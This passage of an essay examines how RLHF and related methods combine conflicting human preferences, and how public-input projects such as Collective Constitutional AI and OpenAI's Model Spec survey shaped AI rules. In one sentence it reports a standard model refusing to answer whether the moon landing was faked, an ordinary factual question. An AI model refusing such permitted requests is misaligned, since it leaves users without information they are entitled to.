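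Pairwise choices also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. In their example, 80% of users come from richer families and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1, while it is worth 20 to the other 20%. Mentioning the grant has an average value of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but 80% of annotators would choose the answer without it, so RLHF would train the chatbot to leave it out.

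Siththaranjan and colleagues concede that giving full weight to the intensity of preferences would give the most influence to the people with the most extreme ones. Annotators can also gain influence under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. For example, someone who wants her favourite answer to win can vote against its strongest rival in every comparison, even when she prefers the rival.

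Similar problems arise when annotators follow different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons and 25.1% for one trained on both.

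Their remedy was a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of just one. A wide range suggests that the answer looks good by one standard and bad by another. When they judged answers by the low end of the range, the share of harmful choices fell to 13.4%, while the model's accuracy in recognising helpful answers to ordinary prompts fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This method can detect disagreement without a record of who made each choice, but the developer still has to decide what to do about it.

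### How much users can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how far a trained model can fall short of the best possible average value for its users. They assume that each user gives every answer a value between 0 and 1. Distortion is the highest average value any model could achieve divided by the average value the trained model achieves, measured for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while 2.5 means that users may get only 40% of the value that was possible.

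The results depend on a number β, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If β is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99% of the time. If the two values differ by only 0.1, that falls to 62%.

Some loss of average value is unavoidable. Suppose β is 5 and a fifth of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining four-fifths value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A's supporters choose it 99% of the time, and its opponents choose it 38% of the time because they see little difference between the answers. A therefore wins about half of its comparisons (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38), and so does every other answer, even though A has an average value of 0.20 and the others only 0.08. If each person makes one comparison, no method can distinguish A from the rest. With many other answers available, any method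 will probably choose one with 40% of A's average value.

The main alternative that Gölz and colleagues examined is Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two versions of the language model. Both answer the same prompt, and the version whose answer people prefer wins. The goal is to find a version that no other version can beat more than half the time. If training could change the model without limit, the model would always give the original committee answer B, which beats both of the others. For the committee with a cycle, it would give A a third of the time, B a ninth and C five-ninths.

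When β is large, the bounds on distortion are roughly as follows:

| Method | No limit on how far training changes the model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |

Nash learning therefore has the best guarantee possible with this information. Its exact distortion is (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β), or 2.53 when β is 5. RLHF without a limit has a higher distortion, but no more than the square of Nash learning's, which is 6.42 when β is 5.

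RLHF's worst results occur when annotators have mostly compared answers that the model rarely gives. Suppose they have mostly compared answers A and B with a third answer, C, which the model almost never gives. Nearly everyone slightly prefers A to B and greatly prefers C to both, but a tiny minority loves B. The minority's votes for B over C can give B a higher score than A. Because RLHF limits how far training can move the model from its original behavior, training can't make C common, so it makes the model give B.

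These are worst cases, and RLHF may do much better with real populations. Gölz and colleagues also leave open whether the exponential losses could occur if answers appeared in annotators' comparisons about as often as the model writes them. A more modest conclusion is that developers using RLHF should pay attention to which answers they ask people to compare.

Collecting more information from each annotator would also help. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between passionate supporters and opponents. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart. Response times may also indicate how strongly people feel, since people tend to decide faster when they care more.

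### Scoring an answer that everyone likes less

A real reward model can't give each answer an independent score, because it must also score answers that nobody has compared. It relies on features that answers have in common. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They examined two conditions:

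- Pareto optimality, the counterpart of Arrow's weak Pareto condition: the ranking must follow any unanimous preference between two answers.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, it must do so.

In the original committee, the majority's ranking is B, C, A. The Borda count always satisfies the first condition, but it breaks the second here because it ties A and C. Ge and colleagues proved that linear reward models trained in the usual way can break both conditions.

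A small example shows how the reward model can contradict a unanimous preference. Suppose answers have two features, detail and accuracy. Sixty per cent of annotators value each point of detail at 1 and each point of accuracy at 5. The other 40% dislike detail, valuing it at −5, and value accuracy at 1. The annotators compare only A, B and C, and the reward model then also has to score D and E:

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Learned score |
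|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 7 | −9 | 0.54 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 6 | −4 | 0.27 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | −5 | 0.27 |

Every comparison among A, B and C splits 60 to 40, so the best-fitting scores for these answers are evenly spaced. The model can produce these scores by weighting detail at 0.27 and accuracy at zero. Everyone values accuracy and prefers D to E, but the model then scores E higher.

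In this example nobody had compared D with E, but Ge and colleagues proved that the same failure can occur even when the data include the unanimous comparison. The model uses the same weights for every answer, so fitting the other comparisons may make it get that one wrong. According to Halpern and colleagues, later work extended the result to more complex reward models. Perfect unanimity is rare, so few developers will meet this exact problem, but every standard voting rule respects unanimous preferences.

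Ge and colleagues also designed a linear rule, based on Copeland's, that satisfies both conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines the drawbacks of imposing these conditions on reward models. Satisfying them would remove a clear defect but would not settle how to handle the many questions on which people disagree.

### Protecting the people who do worst

One proposal is to maximise the reward of the worst-off group, as MaxMin-RLHF does. If a first choice is worth 2 points, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0, this rule would choose answer B for the nine-member committee, because it gives everyone at least one point. Taken literally, the rule would make 99% of users much worse off to help the remaining 1% slightly. It also requires comparing how well different groups are doing, which Arrow thought made no sense.

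*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less extreme version, in which a developer would maximise average welfare only among models that keep every person above a chosen floor. The floor could be, for example, how well each person would do with a model that chose between answers at random. The calculation gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor.

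Tests of the idea used preference data from four areas, including 2,387 annotators' choices between chatbot answers. Some of these annotators were worse off than under random choice when the model maximised average welfare, and some were also worse off under standard RLHF. A floor on each person's welfare removed these losses but reduced average welfare, and the reduction grew as the floor rose. Most of the reduction came from a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

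Wojtowicz and colleagues also found a different voting rule in RLHF. If the model chooses between two answers with the probabilities its scores imply, instead of always giving the higher-scoring one, its average effect on each person's welfare is the same as if it settled every choice by asking a randomly drawn annotator. This result assumes that people's preferences depend linearly on an answer's features, and that the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training.

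This result is compatible with the Borda result because the two describe different uses of the same scores. The Borda count gives the order of the scores, which matters when training pushes the model towards the highest-scoring answer. A random draw describes a model that keeps giving both answers in proportion to their support. People can gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count, but if one person's choice will settle a question between two answers, nobody gains by naming the answer she likes less.

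Random choice can also lower average welfare. If most people slightly prefer one answer and a few desperately need the other, it will usually give the first. In the worst case the loss has no limit, though the losses in the four datasets were limited. In two of the datasets, on allocating kidneys and distributing donated food, people mostly agreed about what was better and differed over how much it mattered.

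### Several models instead of one

A developer could also use several sets of scores instead of one. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that group annotators by demographics or by their choices, and train a reward model for each group. Users could then choose the model that suits them. This works for questions such as how formal a chatbot should be, where one person's answer hardly affects anyone else. It doesn't determine what a shared model should do when its behaviour affects other people, such as whether it should help someone write propaganda. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalised models may narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

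Another method trains a small set of reward models without grouping the annotators, and weights the models so that together they reproduce the annotators' disagreements. If four-ninths of annotators prefer A to B, the reward models that score A above B should have four-ninths of the total weight. The nine-member committee would need at most three reward models, one for each ranking. The system could pick one of them at random for each answer.

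This is proportional in a similar sense to the method of equal shares, which let different groups in Aarau each have some projects funded. A chatbot answers many questions, so developers can divide its answers among points of view, though they can't divide a single answer. But people may not find the result acceptable even if each point of view gets a fair share of the answers. With the three reward models for the committee, A would come up 44% of the time, C 33% and B 22%. On average, members would get their favourite answer 36% of the time and their last choice 40% of the time. If the model always gave B, only 22% of members would get their favourite, but nobody would get their last choice.

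In the German survey, people's least-liked party affected acceptance more than their favourite did, which suggests that many members would prefer B every time. They might feel differently if each of a thousand conversations gave them another chance of getting the answer they wanted. The system could also avoid the lottery by presenting several views in one answer, though this works better for questions about politics than for requests for a decision.

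### Should developers combine preferences at all?

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should choose deliberately how to combine people's judgements. RLHF already combines conflicting judgements, but how it does so is hard to see. Every developer has to decide whose judgements to collect, what to ask people and how to combine the answers. Social choice theorists have studied these problems for decades and know many of the mistakes to avoid.

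The choice of voters may matter as much as the counting rule. Developers have often recruited annotators through online labour platforms, whose workers are not a random sample of the people a model will affect. Conitzer and colleagues suggest selecting a representative group as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting the people affected elect representatives. They also suggest letting people choose how to give their views, for example by comparing answers, rating them or commenting in their own words.

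Conitzer and colleagues expect this approach to make AI systems fairer, give developers more accurate information on factual questions and win "broader buy-in". Voting theory supports the first two claims. The paper presents broader buy-in as likely but does not test it, and evidence from human groups gives reason for caution. In the Swedish experiments, better procedures often made decisions seem fairer but seldom made people more willing to accept them. The participants also knew who had made the decision, whereas most chatbot users never learn how developers combined the annotators' choices.

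Other researchers object that preferences are the wrong thing to combine. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that a list of preferences leaves out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Preferring something also doesn't make it acceptable. A majority of annotators might enjoy answers that mock a minority, and a perfect voting rule would pass that preference on. The paper instead proposes aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards.

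*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that a preference records what someone concluded but not why. Two annotators may reject the same medical answer, one because it is wrong and the other because it is blunt. Their votes look identical, although the first objection calls for a correction and the second for kinder wording. Without the reasons, a developer also can't tell whether people's preferences later changed because they understood more or just because fashions changed.

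These are good objections to treating annotators' choices as a full account of what people value. But people will disagree about the standards for an assistant too, so those negotiating them will still need a way to decide. *Position* (2026) shares the criticism of preferences but doubts that negotiation will solve the problem, because people with harmful values could get those values endorsed. It argues for a minimum standard that no group's preferences can override. However, someone would have to set that minimum, and others will dispute it. The objection therefore mostly changes what a group should decide together, from answers to principles, and the group still needs a decision rule. Some developers have already asked members of the public to help draft such principles.

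### Has anyone asked the people affected?

None of these researchers seem to have tested whether the people affected accept the results. Ge and colleagues and Gölz and colleagues proved theorems. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how often reward models preferred harmful answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues came closest by estimating how well each rule would serve real annotators, but they inferred this from choices the annotators had already made. Their estimates don't measure acceptance, since someone might resent the model even if their estimated welfare is above the floor, or accept being outvoted even if it is below.

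A direct test would not be very difficult. Researchers could collect preferences on a set of contested prompts, then train one model by standard RLHF, another with a welfare floor and a third as a proportional mixture. They would then randomly assign each participant a model and ask how fair it was and whether they would accept its use for everyone. The most useful ratings would come from people whose preferred responses had lost. Half of the participants could also read how the researchers had combined people's preferences, since the Zurich students rated the method of equal shares as fairer once they knew how it worked.

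Such a test would have to let people know whether they were outvoted, which chatbot users seldom do. A voter in Aarau could look up which projects had lost and how many people had supported them, but someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can't tell whether most annotators disagreed with her, whether paraphrases changed the result, or whether nobody was asked about that question.

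## Asking the public what an AI system should do

Some organisations have asked people how an AI system should behave. A food charity had its staff, donors and volunteers help design an algorithm, and they judged the result fair. Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles that members of the public had voted on, and OpenAI surveyed people about the rules for its models. Neither company reported asking participants whether they accepted the result, and OpenAI turned down some of what its respondents wanted.

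### A food charity's algorithm

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and canteens with organisations such as food pantries, and volunteers deliver it. On a busy day, one employee had to place more than 100 donations. Employees often chose organisations they remembered from recent deliveries, and 20% of the organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for volunteers, so the charity had to weigh need against distance.

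Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, describe how 23 participants helped to settle this over the course of a year:

1. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed in distance, poverty rate and other factors, and chose who should get a donation. A computer model learned that person's priorities from the choices.
2. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, then chose whether the rules or the learned model represented them better. Ten chose the learned model.
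3. For each donation, all 23 models ranked the eligible organisations, and a weighted Borda count combined the rankings.
4. An employee saw the top twelve organisations, along with how each group of participants had ranked them, and made the final choice.

People can't vote on every donation, so models of their preferences can vote for them. On new comparisons, the learned models matched their participants' choices about 83% of the time on average. The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. One employee wrote rules that favoured poor areas, but she gave more weight to travel time when choosing between two options. She kept the model based on her choices because it better matched what she considered important in practice.

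The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, and all but one wanted the weights to depend on people's roles. On average they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Because only three employees took part, each employee's model counted about eight times as much as each donor's. Most participants wanted the staff to have the largest share because the staff ran the operation and knew it best.

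### Fairer, but not always more trusted

In Lee and colleagues' study, all the participants said they thought the algorithm fairer and trusted it more because the charity had been open and had included several groups. Eight came to view the charity more favourably, some because they had experienced how difficult the choices were, and four felt more motivated to work with it.

One volunteer, by contrast, trusted the charity less after she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair because many people had built it. Showing people how others voted can reassure them, but it can also reveal that those in charge have different priorities.

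These interviews are encouraging but weak evidence. There was no comparison group that received an algorithm without having a say in it, and the interviewers were from the team that had built the algorithm. One donor said he considered it fair partly because he had come to know and trust the researchers. The participants had also not yet experienced the algorithm's decisions, so none had lost a donation because of it.

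A test on 1,760 past donations suggested that the algorithm would have spread food more widely. The half of recipient organisations that got the least would have received about 20% of donations instead of 5%. The median distance would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Some of the apparent improvement might disappear in use, because the simulation checked only some practical constraints, such as opening hours, while the employees had to find an organisation that could take the food that day.

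The people who ate the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people usually didn't know where the food came from, and that the charity didn't have their contact details for privacy reasons. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

### Choosing principles with Polis

A chatbot affects far more people than a food charity does, and its developer can't build a model of each of them. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method instead uses a written list of principles, called a constitution. During training, a language model rather than a human annotator picks the better of two answers, following instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than annotators' choices.

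Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, let members of the public write an AI constitution. Anthropic carried out the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. They recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools did not let them match it by race. They excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because such people had given poor data in a pilot. In a March 2023 survey, only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the exclusion may have left out a large part of the public.

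The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. The researchers started the list with 21 examples to show what a useful statement looked like, and based seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything that training on principles could not achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This left 275 statements.

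Polis sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote, and here it found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the estimated share of each group that agrees:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose participants are split into two groups, one twice the size of the other. A statement supported by everyone in the larger group and 64% of the smaller group has 88% support overall but a score of only 0.64. A second statement supported by 86% of each group has less support overall but a higher score, 0.74. The lowest score among the statements included in the constitution was 0.723, so only the second statement would have qualified.

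The same kind of multiplication matched people's judgements of compromise better than adding did. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. This is only partly true, because the score does protect a minority that is large and distinctive enough to form its own opinion group. But if 10% of one group objected to a statement that everyone else supported, the score would still be 0.9. That 10% could be a small religious minority objecting on a matter it cares about deeply.

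### From statements to a trained model

The researchers split the statements into separate ideas and kept the 95 with the highest scores. They chose 95 to match the number in Anthropic's standard constitution, because a similar length made the training more likely to work. Three researchers then independently merged similar statements and settled their disagreements by consensus. They reworded each statement as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became the example above.

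About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in the standard one. The public version emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more than the standard version did. It also described what the AI system should do more often than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions:

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
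|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as judged by human raters | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |

None of these differences matters much. On a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability. Raters also compared how harmful the two models were, and the scores differed by 22 points. On the usual scale, that means the higher-scoring model would win about 53% of comparisons. The article calls this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model raters found less harmful.

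The public model reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the standard one, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give a political opinion, in keeping with the public's principles on impartiality. People may want a chatbot to keep out of politics even if they have political opinions themselves. The public model was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the standard model refused to answer.

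These differences suggest that the public's principles had some effect, but the researchers did not directly measure how closely the model followed them. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated this for particular principles. The constitution also had no rule for resolving conflicts between its principles, so this was left to the model. Two participants might both endorse giving thorough answers and avoiding harm, but disagree about how to answer a question on dangerous drugs. The high levels of agreement may therefore partly reflect how general the statements were.

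### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI asked people about specific answers instead of general principles. Its Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some changes to the document, though OpenAI acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect a broad range of views.

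OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort from August 2025, a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and explained each ranking. OpenAI had chosen the prompts and generated the answers.

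OpenAI tested whether people agreed with the Model Spec by having its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the document. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was especially high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If OpenAI compared the answers in pairs, as it did in later work, guessing would produce 50% agreement. The company also concedes that earlier training on human preferences probably affected how the model interpreted the Model Spec, so some of the agreement could come from that training rather than from the document itself.

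OpenAI had a researcher read the participants' responses and propose changes. It also had an AI model propose changes and test whether they would bring its own rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated method missed, including how people wanted a chatbot to handle an indirect sign of suicidal intent. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals and decided which to adopt.

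### What OpenAI adopted and what it refused

According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary of the announcement, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic. It did not adopt two other things that participants supported:

- They wanted models to write more political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals with political messages on a large scale.
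- They wanted models to be able to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI put this off until it had done more research and product work.

The adopted change clarified an existing rule, while the other two proposals would have relaxed restrictions. Three proposals are too few to establish a pattern, but OpenAI says it is less likely to change rules that users can't override.

OpenAI had a good reason to hesitate over tailored political messages. Participants judged one conversation at a time and had no reason to consider the effect of millions of such messages. These messages would put the voters who received them at more risk than the users who requested them. The case for overruling participants on erotica is less clear because it would mainly affect consenting adults, although OpenAI also mentions children's safety and emotional reliance on chatbots.

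OpenAI did not check with the participants that it had interpreted their views correctly. It lists this among the study's limitations, along with the concern that people may find a partly automated process hard to understand and therefore not legitimate enough.

### Asking people for their reasons

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published more of the survey data. Besides ranking answers, participants had rated criteria for what a good answer should do or avoid, from −10 to 10, and could add their own. The dataset covers 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. It partly addresses the objection that knowing which of two answers someone prefers doesn't show why.

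The criteria sometimes conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary, and another was that it should explain the Islamic context. OpenAI also produced a shorter version of the dataset with up to four compatible and highly rated criteria per prompt. For this question, the shorter version kept the criteria for a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality but dropped the one for Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

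The scoring of the full dataset also favours criteria that more people rated, because it multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion written by OpenAI and rated by 16 people would count twice as much as one with the same average rating from a single person. The criteria that participants added were each rated only by the person who wrote them, so they usually start at a disadvantage. Giving more weight to criteria that more people have rated is sensible, but showing the new ones to other participants, as Polis does, would have tested them too.

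In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. They preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, and the scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of comparisons. The criteria therefore partly predict what people like, but OpenAI didn't ask whether people would accept a model trained on those criteria.

OpenAI said in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that public feedback had led to many changes to the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The public can comment but has no vote. Other developers have collected preferences on a larger scale without asking the public to decide particular rules. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, for example, introduces a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries, released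 by Meta.

### The case that public input confers legitimacy

The supporters of these projects hope that public participation will make decisions about AI more legitimate as well as better informed. Lee and colleagues cite research suggesting that participation makes a governing institution more legitimate, and add that people know their own needs best. OpenAI says that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that AI systems should follow principles that people widely consider fair. They suggest that people may be happy with the results of a fair process even if they disagree about the principles.

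The last claim is about perceived legitimacy and acceptance, so researchers can test it. The Swedish experiments give reason for doubt, since procedures that seemed fairer seldom increased acceptance. The other arguments are mainly about normative legitimacy, and their strength depends on how much control the organisation keeps:

| | Food charity | Public constitution | OpenAI's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
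| What people judged | Pairs of possible recipients | Short statements | Four answers per prompt |
| How their views were combined | Weighted Borda count | Agreement multiplied across opinion groups | Researchers and an AI model looked for patterns |
| What the organisers decided | The final choice for each donation | Which statements to allow, how many to use and how to word them | The prompts and every change to the rules |
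| Participants' reported views of the result | Interviews about fairness and trust | None | None |

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) argues that participatory AI projects vary widely and lack shared principles or accountability. The table gives this some support, since "public input" can mean helping to set the voting weights or just ranking answers that a company wrote.

### Small samples and company agendas

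A random sample of 1,000 chatbot users would usually measure support for a rule among all users to within about three percentage points, so sample size is not a serious problem, although it is a common objection. Selection is a bigger concern, because these surveys left out people who were unfamiliar with AI or couldn't read English. OpenAI's sample also averaged fewer than 40 people per country outside the United States. Even a random sample that small could easily be wrong by 15 points, so the survey can't establish what people in Kenya or Japan want.

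Defenders reply that these are first attempts. OpenAI plans to include more people, and Huang and colleagues recommend repeating their process in other countries, with more explanation where people know little about AI. These changes would improve the sample, but its members still wouldn't have authority over anyone else, which is the problem Lafont raised about citizens' assemblies.

A larger sample would also leave the company in control of the agenda. Anthropic's participants could propose rules for a chatbot's behaviour, but they were not asked whether Anthropic should release the chatbot or what data it should train on. OpenAI's participants responded to prompts the company had selected. Afghan villagers had a similar problem when they voted on projects from their council's list.

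Huang and colleagues reply that people need some guidance. In pilots without example statements, participants were often confused and proposed things outside the project's scope. Huang and colleagues also think the 21 examples are unlikely to have changed the result much, since participants voted on 275 statements. This is a reasonable defence of the examples, but not of the limits on what people could discuss. The food charity's process was more open in this respect, because the researchers took the factors in the algorithm from earlier interviews with the people involved.

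### Input that a company can refuse

OpenAI's participants could not make the company follow their advice. The public constitution was not binding either, since the experiment compared two research models and did not decide which principles Anthropic's products would follow. Critics can therefore say that a company gets credit for consulting people without giving up any power.

Defenders reply that someone has to consider what a survey leaves out. OpenAI's reviewers looked at safety risks, whether a model could reliably infer a user's intentions, and other practical constraints. At the food charity, nearly all participants were glad that an employee made the final choice, since she might have information that the algorithm lacked. But a company also has its own interests. One of the three goals at the start of the Model Spec is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", and the public can't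 check how much this goal affected a particular decision.

A company could limit its discretion without promising to adopt every proposal. Before a survey, it could say which rules are open to change, how much support a proposal needs and what reasons would justify a refusal. An outside body could then check whether the company had kept to these terms. OpenAI published its reasons for refusing some proposals, which allows people to criticise those reasons, but it both set the standard and judged whether the proposals met it.

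### People who never hear of it

Most people affected by an AI system will never know that anyone asked the public what it should do. Many Irish voters didn't know about the citizens' assembly that led to the 2024 referendums, and a survey about a chatbot's rules gets far less publicity.

OpenAI's answer is to publish the Model Spec and the survey data so that anyone can examine and criticise them. Lee and colleagues similarly said they would look for a way to include the people who ate the donated food. Publication gives researchers and journalists something to check, which could make the process more legitimate even for users who never read what was published. But users who haven't heard of the process can't feel that it was fair.

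A company could tell users more directly when it has overruled the public. For example, a chatbot that declines to write a tailored political message could link to the rule, the survey result and OpenAI's reasons for overruling that result. This would be more honest than mentioning only that the company had consulted the public. It might also make some users less willing to accept the refusal, since overruling advice reduced political support in the Belgian experiment.
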